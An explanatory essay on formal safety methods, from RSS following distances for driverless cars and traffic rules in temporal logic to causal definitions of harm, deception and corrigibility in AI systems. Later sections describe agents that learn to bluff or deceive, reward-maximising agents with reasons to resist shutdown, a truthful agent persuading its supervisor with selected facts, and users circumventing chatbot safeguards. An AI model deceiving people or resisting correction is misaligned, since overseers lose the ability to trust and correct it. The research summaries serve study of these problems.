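| Do not hit someone from behind | A minimum distance to the car in front. If the gap gets smaller, the rear car must brake at a set rate or harder once its reaction time is over |
| Do not cut in recklessly | A minimum sideways distance, large enough that both cars can drift towards each other during the reaction time and then correct without touching |
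| Right of way is given, not taken | Priority for one of two crossing routes. A car without priority must be able to stop before the other route. A car with priority must still brake for someone already in its way if it has room |
| Be careful where visibility is limited | The car must allow for a road user in every hidden place, moving at any speed that is not "unreasonable" |
| Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another | If someone else breaks the rules, the car must brake or swerve to escape, as long as it still meets its duties to everyone else |

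Two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both lengthways and sideways. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are always too close lengthways, so the danger begins when one drifts too close to the other, and both must then correct sideways. For cars in the same lane, the danger begins when the gap between them becomes too short, and the rear car must brake.

### The safe following distance

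The distance for the first rule follows from a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it reacts and then brakes only as hard as the rules require. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the reaction time, a the greatest acceleration during that time, b_r the lowest braking rate of the rear car and b_f the highest braking rate of the front car.

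While reacting, the rear car covers v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² and speeds up to v_r + a × ρ. From that speed, it needs (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_r) to stop. The front car stops within v_f² ÷ (2 × b_f). The safe distance is the difference between the two stopping distances, or zero if the result is negative:

distance = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_f).

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the reaction time is one second, the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 26 metres during the reaction time and reaches 27 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 91 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 39. The safe distance is therefore 26 + 91 − 39 = 78 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the safe distance is 48 metres.

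Comparing the stopping points is enough only if the front car can brake harder than the rear car, as the original proof assumes. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study supported by Mobileye's owner Intel, found that the formula can miss a collision when the rear car can brake harder. Suppose the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car would stop first. But the gap shrinks by 3 metres during the reaction time and another 4.5 metres before the rear car has slowed to the front car's speed, so the cars must start at least 7.5 metres apart. The paper adds a second formula for this case.

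### Choosing the numbers

The formula is exact, but nothing in it determines how hard the cars should be assumed to brake. These are some of the results for two cars at 25 m/s:

| Assumption | Reaction time | Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak braking behind | 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 78 m |
| Stronger braking behind | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 48 m |
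| Front car could stop instantly | 1 s | 6 m/s² | no limit | 87 m |
| Koopman and colleagues, good grip for both | 0.5 s | 5.9 m/s² | 9.8 m/s² | 41 m |
| Koopman and colleagues, rear car on ice | 0.5 s | 0.5 m/s² | 9.8 m/s² | 695 m |

(The last two rows also assume slightly stronger acceleration during the reaction time, 2.9 m/s².)

The rear car's designers cannot know how hard the car in front can brake. If they assume too low a maximum braking rate, a car with better tyres can brake harder than that and cause a collision that the proof was supposed to exclude. If they assume no limit, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which is unworkable in normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set "reasonable values", possibly different ones for self-driving cars and human drivers, or for dry and icy roads.

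The vagueness of "reasonable care" now lies in the choice of parameters. That is still progress, because regulators can debate whether to assume a car will brake at 4 or 6 m/s² and see that the choice changes the gap by 30 metres. Countries can also choose different values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

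Recent work has adapted the model to other purposes. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving functions that run outside the car. In the example with braking at 6 m/s², a network delay of 0.1 seconds would add 3.6 metres to the safe distance. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses the following distance to space aircraft in urban air corridors, but notes that the rule does not guarantee good traffic flow.

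*ScenePilot* (2026) generates test situations that a car could physically survive but that its driving software fails to handle. It uses distances based on the vehicles' physical limits instead of RSS distances, which are intentionally conservative and by which many survivable situations would count as unsafe.

### What is reasonably foreseeable

In 2022, the standards body IEEE published standard 2846, which addresses what a car may assume about other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022) gives the example of someone who could jump sideways into the road at any moment. Drivers rely on experience of what is reasonably foreseeable rather than planning for everything that is physically possible.

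The standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models for a set of driving scenarios. One such assumption might be that the car in front brakes no harder than some limit. The standard is technology-neutral, so developers can use RSS or another model. A companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), describes ways to choose and check values for these assumptions, and to update them as a situation develops. IEEE warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE also lists a 2025 amendment, 2846a, to the original standard.

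Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving scenarios and expressed the assumptions as bounds on how other road users move. Driving data can show how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², but how rare an event must be before a car may ignore it is again a decision about tolerable risk. If cars in front braked harder than the chosen limit in one emergency stop out of 10,000, engineers could at least put that figure into a hazard analysis, which they cannot do with the phrase "reasonably foreseeable".

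### What the proof guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if all road users follow the rules and the assumptions hold. Two cars must enter a dangerous situation before they can collide. At that moment they are still just far enough apart for the required response to work, and this response keeps them apart until the situation is safe again or they can no longer collide. The same argument applies the next time they get too close.

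The argument works for a whole road because a car can calculate its duty to every other vehicle separately and then obey the strictest one. This depends on choosing rules that don't conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that duty could clash with the duty to brake for the car in front.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved that cars obeying the rules for following and braking do not collide. The proof used KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The method also extends the proof to program code, which the researchers ran in simulation to check whether the cars moved as the model assumed.

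RSS defines a road user as responsible for an accident if they did not respond as the rules require. By definition, then, a car that always complies is never to blame. The stronger result is that no collisions occur if every road user complies.

Under RSS, vehicles can collide without either being to blame. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s follows another, which swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. Even braking at 10 m/s², the following car needs 45 metres to stop, more than many drivers leave on a motorway. Under RSS, the following car may assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. If the car in front has broken that rule and the following car has no room to swerve, the following car hits the stationary vehicle without having broken a rule itself.

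### Ice, sensors and pedestrians

The proof no longer applies if the rear car brakes less well than assumed. On a downhill road, the greatest possible braking rate is

g × (μ × cos θ − sin θ),

where g is 9.81 m/s², μ is the grip and θ the angle of the slope. With a grip of 0.1, typical of ice, and a slope of 10 percent, the result is zero. The car cannot slow down at all, and no following distance is safe. Curves also use up grip that the car would need for braking. Even the same stretch of road can differ for two cars. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes on a cleared tyre track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

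A car that always allowed for the worst case would leave a gap of hundreds of metres even on a dry summer road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as "flat and dry" or "possible ice patches", and proving safety within each. The car then has to choose the right set, using clues such as a bridge in near-freezing weather or a ball rolling into the street. This separates what engineers can prove from what needs a probability, which is how often the car chooses the wrong set, though they accept that the uncertainty remains. A weather service the car relies on for this choice becomes safety-critical.

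The formula also needs the speed and distance of the car in front. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car cannot guarantee it will avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that it fails to detect. The RSS rules do not depend on how a car makes its decisions, so a conventional program could apply them as a safety cage around a learned driving policy. However, a learned detector that supplies the distances would need as much evidence as it would without RSS.

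Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with detection separately. They want to reach 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving by combining sensor systems that fail independently. As with the freight train's cameras, it would undermine that calculation if the systems missed the same things.

For pedestrians, the result depends on how predictable people are. In one of the paper's examples, someone standing on a residential street may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then stop at the same rate. They cover 25 centimetres in each phase, so the car must be able to stay half a metre away. A child chasing a ball may not stop, and after two seconds at that acceleration would be four metres away. (For a person running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of about 15 metres, but the stated parameters give only about 5.)

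### Whether blame is the right target

The forum post *proveably safe self driving cars* claimed that cars following RSS would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". A reader called this plainly false, because roads can be slippery and pedestrians do not follow RSS. The reader added that neither they nor the post's author cared about responsibility for its own sake, and that the post was about proving certain outcomes impossible. The author changed "have" to "cause" and defended the narrower claim, arguing that nobody can drive anywhere without some risk of hitting a person who jumps out from behind an obstacle, so a safe car is one that drives responsibly.

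A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with vehicles on all sides, cannot stop one of them from hitting it, so a car that had to guarantee it would never be in an accident could not drive there. But a rule about blame can permit avoidable deaths. Under RSS, a car with a green light may pass a pedestrian waiting at a crossing at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible. The death would still count in a positive risk balance. The fifth rule requires the car to compensate for other people's mistakes when it can, but not to slow down in advance for every mistake someone might make. RSS therefore works better as one safety constraint among several than as a replacement for a limit on total harm.

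The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objected that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a car would need an exact measure of its uncertainty about things it has never encountered. Another commenter suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how much researchers can reduce the assumptions. The author renamed the post accordingly. That wording describes the RSS proof well, because the result depends on assumptions about braking rates and pedestrians.

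Blame also depends on the model used to assign it. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates dangerous encounters and then replaces the target car's response with that of a reference model. It mainly uses a model that brakes gradually, because this resembles human driving more closely than a switch between "safe" and "unsafe" does. It also uses RSS and one other model to check whether the verdict changes with the reference.

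### Traffic law in temporal logic

RSS interprets the duty of care and does not cover the whole traffic code. It also uses equations of motion rather than formal logic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that nobody can therefore derive the logical consequences of the RSS rules. Other researchers translate the law itself into logic, so that a program can check a recorded or planned drive for violations.

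In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff translated motorway rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 international treaty, into higher-order logic, which can express statements about every moment of a drive. The convention allows braking only for safety reasons and requires brake lights. "Safety reasons" proved too abstract to formalise, so the formal rule checks only the lights. For the safe distance, they assumed that both cars brake at the same moment and equally hard. Two cars at the same speed could then drive almost bumper to bumper, although Rizaldi and Althoff note that real drivers need time to react.

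One of their formulas also contains a mistake. They write that a car must keep to the rightmost free lane unless it is a priority vehicle or is overtaking. The printed formula has "or" where it needs "and", so it applies to any car that is not a priority vehicle or is not overtaking, which means that ordinary cars may not overtake.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, guard against such errors with an intermediate step. They combine German law, the convention and court decisions into a precise sentence in ordinary language, which lawyers can check, before they write the formula. They use metric temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Their rule for the safe distance, slightly abbreviated, is

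G(same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](cut-in begins) ⟹ safe distance).

G means "at every moment", ∧ "and", ¬ "not", and ⟹ "implies". O[0, 3 s] means "at some moment in the last three seconds". So at every moment, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not begin to cut in during the last three seconds, the car must be at a safe distance from it.

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s when another pulls in 5 metres ahead at the same speed. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the rear car reacts in 0.3 seconds without accelerating, then brakes at 10 m/s², while the front car brakes at 10.5 m/s². The safe distance is then 9 metres, so the gap is too short, but the rear car has three seconds to correct it. If it slows by 0.5 m/s² during that time, the gap grows to 7.25 metres. At its lower speed, it needs only 4.9 metres, so it complies. It would not comply under the same formula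 with the braking rates used earlier to calculate the 78 metres.

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 78 percent kept to the speed limit, 63 percent kept the safe distance, and 37 percent obeyed all the rules tested. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* later extended the approach to junctions, where signals, signs and right of way add further cases.

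The low compliance is hard to interpret. Many drivers do follow too closely, and the assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds is already lenient. An automated car that obeyed the rule would leave longer gaps than those drivers do, and other cars could pull into them. After each cut-in, the automated car would have three seconds to restore its gap.

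## Formal definitions of harm, deception and corrigibility

Instruments can measure the speed and braking that a car uses to calculate a safe following distance, but they can't measure harm or deception. Whether an AI system harmed someone depends on what would have happened otherwise, and whether it deceived them depends on what it and they believed. Researchers have tried to define both with causal models, which let them calculate the effects of an action that nobody took.

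A causal model consists of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. In a model of a medical treatment, the variables might be the patient's allergies, the drug and the patient's survival. To find out what would have happened without the drug, analysts leave the allergies as they are, set the drug to "none" and recalculate survival. The result is called a counterfactual. Researchers cannot observe it directly in a clinical trial, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it.

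### Harm in a medical example

In the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a calculation. They express how well off a person is as a number, called utility, and compare the actual result with that of a default action:

harm = max(0, utility after the default action − actual utility).

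If several things could have happened after the default action, they take the average.

The main example in "Counterfactual Harm" compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80 percent, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

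Under this definition, with no treatment as the default, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms the allergic patients who would have recovered without it. If allergy and natural recovery are independent, they make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent of all patients.

That independence is an assumption. If every allergic patient would have recovered untreated, Treatment 2 would harm 20 percent of patients, and if none would have, it would harm nobody. A trial would show the same death rates in both cases as under independence. So a regulator who set a limit on harm in this sense could not check it by counting deaths, the way an engineer can count missed hands.

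Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The action, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022) applies this to the same treatments, taking a cure as the default level because effective treatments exist. Treatment 2 then harms the 20 percent of patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die after it but would have survived Treatment 2, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent. Withholding treatment harms the patients who die untreated but would have been cured by at least one treatment, which is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 46 percent.

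| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Harmed, by Richens and colleagues' definition | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Harmed, by Beckers and colleagues' definition | 46% | 16% | 20% |

Both definitions rank Treatment 1 above Treatment 2, but they rank doing nothing differently. If only Treatment 2 were available, a hospital that simply minimised harm by the first definition would treat nobody, and the death rate would rise from 20 to 50 percent. Beckers and colleagues consider this a serious flaw.

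Richens and colleagues avoid that result by weighing harm against benefit. Treatment 2 saves 40 percent of patients who would otherwise have died, so a hospital would withhold it only if it gave harm more than four times the weight of benefit. They also object to the 16 percent figure because doctors usually judge a medicine against a placebo, and would describe Treatment 1 as less beneficial for some patients than Treatment 2, not as harmful.

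Counting harm separately can change decisions. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the drug's effect by only 2 percent. They also prove that an objective based only on actions and outcomes, as is standard in machine learning, cannot reliably avoid needless harm. Under mild conditions, there is always a possible change in circumstances that would make the best-scoring policy do more harm than necessary, even after retraining. Harm in the theorem is relative to a default action, so people who disagree about the default will also disagree about which policies are harmful.

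### Pre-emption, omission and the baseline

A simple comparison of what happened with what would have happened without an action misses harm when a second cause would have led to the same outcome. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, shortly before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Because the refugees would have died anyway, the bombing doesn't count as harm under this comparison.

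Their definition handles this case with a more refined test of causation, which lets analysts hold some facts fixed while they change the action. The rebels actually killed nobody, because the refugees were already dead. If analysts remove the bomb but still assume that the rebels kill nobody, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths.

Under the same test, a person can count as harming someone they could not have helped. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier only if the officer attempts a rescue, and another only if the officer does not. The second one fires and the soldier dies. Analysts can hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire while supposing that the officer had swum out. The second would not have fired either, so the soldier would have lived.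 The test therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although no rescue could have succeeded.

Richens and colleagues deal with pre-emption by counting only some effects of an action. In the drone example, they would count the bomb's direct effect on the refugees and ignore its effect on the rebels' plans. Beckers and colleagues object that analysts can then get the answer they want by choosing which effects to count.

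Two of Richens and colleagues' cases show why the choice is hard to avoid. In one, a thief steals one dollar from a man, which prevents another thief from stealing two. In the other, a bystander shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same equations, but people tend to think that the thief harmed the man and the bystander did not harm the captive, so something other than the equations has to distinguish the cases.

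Whether an omission counts as harm depends on the default, meaning what the person was entitled to expect. According to Beckers and colleagues, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Likewise, a chatbot that fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction harms the user if the default is a pharmacist's advice, but merely fails to help if the default is having no adviser.

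The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its passenger, Bob, is injured. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. If the model contains only these two options, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him. Strict harm is a stronger verdict, which requires the alternative to be no worse for him than what happened. Bob claims that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that third option, the car strictly harmed him. A manufacturer could get a milder verdict by leaving an option out of its design and then out of the model.

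Matching people's intuitions can also make a definition of harm less useful for safety analysis. *Quantifying Harm* considers driverless cars with a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident per trip at the speed limit and half that risk at 80 percent of the limit. Minimising expected harm favours the slower cars, but most people in the example want the faster ones. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce this preference by treating such small probabilities as zero. Over ten million trips, the faster cars would kill about ten people and the slower ones about five. A safety analysis that rounded both risks to zero could not distinguish SIL 1 from SIL 4.

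The same paper suggests a penalty for policies that harm a listed group much more than the average person. The penalty could apply to vehicles that reduce road deaths overall but kill more pedestrians, provided that pedestrians are a listed group.

These definitions are useful once people have agreed on the default, the available options and the causal model. Engineers would have to settle all three before counting failures, because otherwise each party to an accident could choose the versions that suit it.

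### Deception as behaviour

To deceive someone, in a common philosophical definition, is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Applying this to an AI system requires a way to tell what the system believes and intends. Ward and colleagues proposed tests in 2023 that rely only on behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise them as follows:

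- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement is false.
- An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, it would be willing to switch.
- One agent deceives another about a statement if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the statement, and it does not believe the statement itself.

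A small war game illustrates the tests. A defender is strong with 90 percent probability and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It can stand its ground or retreat. An opponent sees this move and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets two points for not being attacked and one point for standing its ground if strong or retreating if weak.

The opponent attacks only defenders that retreat. A weak defender therefore gets one point for retreating and two for standing its ground, so it bluffs. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak defender would retreat instead, for three points. The defender therefore intends its bluff to prevent an attack.

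The opponent would attack if it had seen that the defender was weak, and hold back if it had seen that the defender was strong. It holds back, so it falsely believes that the defender is strong. The defender stands its ground whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour shows no belief that it is strong, and all three conditions for deception are met.

Testers can apply this definition without looking inside a neural network, as long as they can change what the system observes and what it gains. But the test for belief misses false beliefs that do not affect a decision. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that a drug has no side effects to get them to take it, and the patient would have taken it anyway. Under the definition, the patient has no belief about side effects and the chatbot has not deceived them, though most people would say it had.

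The test can also attribute a belief to an agent that is only making a good bet. In the war game, every defender stands its ground, so the opponent learns nothing from the move. It still puts the probability that the defender is strong at 90 percent, so it holds back. Many people would say that the weak defender had hidden its weakness rather than deceived anyone.

Sahbane and colleagues trained agents in this game and in a second one, where an informed agent reports a number and a partner bets on it. In one round out of ten, the informed agent gains more if the partner bets on the wrong number. Agents trained without safeguards learned to deceive in both games.

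The researchers tried two remedies. The first removes the agent's influence on the other player's decision during training. This produced an honest agent in the war game, but in the number game the agent learned nothing, because helping the partner also requires influencing them. The second, called shielding, checks each new policy for deception and keeps the old one if it finds any. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games.

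The check tries every possible situation, of which the war game has two and the number game has six. It also needs a safe policy to start from and assumes that the other player's behaviour stays the same. A language model can receive far more messages than anyone could try, so testers would have to use a sample. The result would be an estimated rate, and its accuracy would depend on how well the sample represents real use.

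Other definitions are easier to apply to such models. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) looks for regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs in users, especially where a system is optimising for something other than truth. It mostly leaves aside whether the system has beliefs or goals. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* defines strategic deception as attempting to systematically cause a false belief to accomplish some outcome.

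Because of these differences, two laboratories could report different deception rates for the same conversations. A lie that fools nobody can count under Apollo Research's definition, which requires only an attempt, but not under Ward and colleagues' definition, which requires a false belief. A single successful bluff meets Ward and colleagues' definition but not one that requires a pattern.

### Corrigibility

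A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates five criteria that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. Under these criteria, the agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, does not try to get the button pressed, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

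An agent that only maximises reward has a reason to resist shutdown if it expects more reward from continuing. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria in every environment where the agent can tamper with its reward and some catastrophes earn positive reward.

Nayebi's solution gives the agent five objectives and ranks them with weights. The table shows the objectives for one round, in which the agent can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person's answer. The last column gives one set of weights that meets the paper's conditions if the impact penalty is either 0 or −1.

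| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to people | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 7 |
| Keep the off switch usable | 0 if access is unchanged, otherwise as low as −1 | 5 |
| Tell the truth | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Avoid irreversible effects | 0 or −1 | 3 |
| Do the task | −1 to +1 | 1 |

With these weights, the agent always waits, because the worst possible result of waiting (7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1) is better than the best possible result of acting without approval (−7 + 4 + 1 = −2). The total is still a single number, but it avoids the impossibility result because deference outweighs everything else and the proof assumes that nobody changes the objectives.

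Designers can apply the construction only where waiting for approval is safe. Waiting suits an agent that assigns a high expected reward to deleting a company's files, but a blade interlock or an emergency brake would injure people while it waited.

Corrigibility also does not guarantee good results. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2 and shutdown −1, but an inattentive supervisor approves everything, so a fully corrigible agent causes the worse outcome. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the supervisor shuts the agent down whenever acting would be worse than stopping, and that stopping does no harm on average. The second assumption can fail because stopping can itself be harmful, as when a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine.

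The truthfulness objective requires every statement to be true but allows the agent to leave things out. Once the higher objectives are satisfied, the agent chooses the true message with the highest expected task score, given how the supervisor is likely to respond, unless the impact penalty leaves it only one message. If the task score is wrong, the agent could select true facts that persuade the supervisor to approve a bad action. This can be deception under Ward and colleagues' definition, even though the agent never makes a false statement.

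### What the proofs leave to learning

Real systems would have to learn most of these scores from data. Nayebi suggests, for example, using fact-checking tests to measure truthfulness and changes in a model's internal representations to measure impact. The paper bounds the resulting risk. In a single round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

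(planning error + 4 × scoring error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

The Δs are safety margins that follow from the weights. For the weights above, they are 1, 3 and 1, so the second factor is about 2.3.

If the agent plans perfectly and its designers want a failure probability of at most one in 1,000, the learned total score must be accurate to within about 0.0001 on a scale from −20 to 12. The theorem requires this limit to hold in every possible situation, so a truthfulness score that is almost always accurate but fails on one rare topic would not qualify. The paper's abstract instead describes the learning error as a mean squared error. Developers can estimate that from a test set, but an average over test cases does not limit the largest possible error.

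The guarantee becomes much weaker over several rounds, because each safety margin must then exceed everything that later rounds could add to the score. That amount depends on the discount factor, which is how much a point in the next round counts compared with a point now. Nayebi gives 1/3 as the highest discount factor at which the conditions can hold without further measures. That calculation increases one weight at a time, but the weights must also stay in order. To meet both requirements, the discount factor must be below 1/11, so the agent would barely consider later rounds. For higher discount factors, Nayebi proposes clipping rewards to limit the effect of later rounds.

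Even with a discount factor of 0.09, the bound soon becomes useless as rounds are added, because the formula for several rounds multiplies the error by about 136 for three rounds and by almost 3 billion for ten. The bound in the proof that people benefit over several rounds is meaningful only if the agent's task score is always the highest possible, and in that case it allows no error.

Nayebi also shows that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof relies on the known result that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Someone could build an agent that breaks the rules if and only if a given program stops, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem.

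This result rules out a universal test that would clear any AI system for unlimited use. It does not prevent engineers from verifying an agent they designed to be verifiable, and Nayebi proves that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general three-part framework for proving safety properties of AI systems. A world model predicts how a system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

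Their main argument is that testing cannot rule out failures that nobody has found. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also hide a trigger for bad behaviour that is practically impossible to find without already knowing it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

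A proof about a world model applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error probability of one in 10,000 per step, the probability of having made no errors is 90 percent after about 1,000 steps and 37 percent after 10,000. Demonstrating that error probability by testing alone would take about 30,000 independent steps without an error, so the framework reduces the need for testing but does not remove it.

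People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could allow for a set of human behaviours, and the verifier would check that the system is safe under each one. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) treats other drivers in a similar way. In both approaches, a wider set of behaviours protects more people but can restrict the system too much, which in RSS can leave the car unable to drive.

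### Whether the specification is the unsolved part

The framework can only be as good as its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of writing a specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 means no specification. The last column of the table adds examples.

| Level | Type of specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People judge the system intuitively | A panel rates a chatbot's answers |
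| 2 | Ordinary language that an AI system interprets | "Do not give harmful medical advice" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The minimum following distance in RSS |
| 4 | Formal logic in which networks recognise some concepts | "Brake for pedestrians", with a learned pedestrian detector |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people check | Traffic law that AI translates into logic and lawyers review |
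| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A general definition of harm |
| 7 | Everything that people want in every context | None exists |

At level 4, the proof does not cover the network's errors, so the learned component needs separate evidence, as it does under RSS.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that specifications become harder to write as systems become more general. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the world model would have to predict what happens to each person who follows the advice. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. Either way, people disagree about borderline cases of harm. A critic can therefore accept that proofs are better than tests and still object that the framework leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

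They reply that designers can often replace a concept such as harm with a simpler one. The specification for an AI system that develops medicines could limit how dangerous the molecules may be, and a car's specification could require lawful driving and forbid collisions. Designers also don't have to describe the best possible outcome, only a standard that the system can fully meet. A system that has met the standard gains nothing by going further, whereas a reward without an upper limit always leaves a reason to find another loophole.

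The blade interlock supports this reply. Its designers required the brake to act before anyone could lift the cover 5 mm, without defining injury in general. This requirement also forbids many harmless situations, such as an open cover with nobody nearby. A coarse criterion like this is enough if it rules out everything dangerous and leaves the machine useful.

Such a criterion is much harder to find for a chatbot that advises nurses. A rule against mentioning any dose would prevent wrong doses but make the chatbot useless for much of its work. A rule that allows only doses from an approved list is more practical but would permit a listed dose that is unsafe for a patient with failing kidneys. Adding kidney function to the rule would fix that case but not others. The reply therefore works best for systems with a narrow task and a few known hazards, where engineers could already write specifications.

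More recent work has concentrated on the world model and the verifier. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that can be formally analysed and refine them as they act. It cites methods that measure how far a simplified model differs from the original, and others that improve an agent's policy while guaranteeing safety. The paper presents the combination of these methods as a vision rather than a finished system. If the combination works, an agent could detect when its behaviour departs from a specification, but detecting harmful advice would still require a specification of which advice is harmful.

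## Integrity levels for general-purpose models

A chatbot that advises nurses is hard to specify, even though its designers know who will use it and why. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is harder to specify because people use it for many tasks that nobody fixed in advance. Some developers have drawn up scales of levels for deciding what precautions such a model needs. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan suggest these scales as a possible analogue of SILs.

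Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels. Both companies require stronger safeguards once a model can do more dangerous things. In Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, the third level applied to a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company then had to protect the model's parameters against theft and stop the model from giving such help.

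| | SILs | Developers' levels |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a level | The risk from a specific hazardous event | A dangerous capability of the model |
| What the level demands | A target failure rate, minimum redundancy and prescribed techniques | Security for the parameters and safeguards against misuse |
| Does it name a failure rate? | Yes, a band for each level | No |
| Who sets the scale | An international standards body | The developer, under voluntary commitments |
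| Who checks | An assessor, who must be more independent at higher levels | Mainly the developer, sometimes with invited reviewers |

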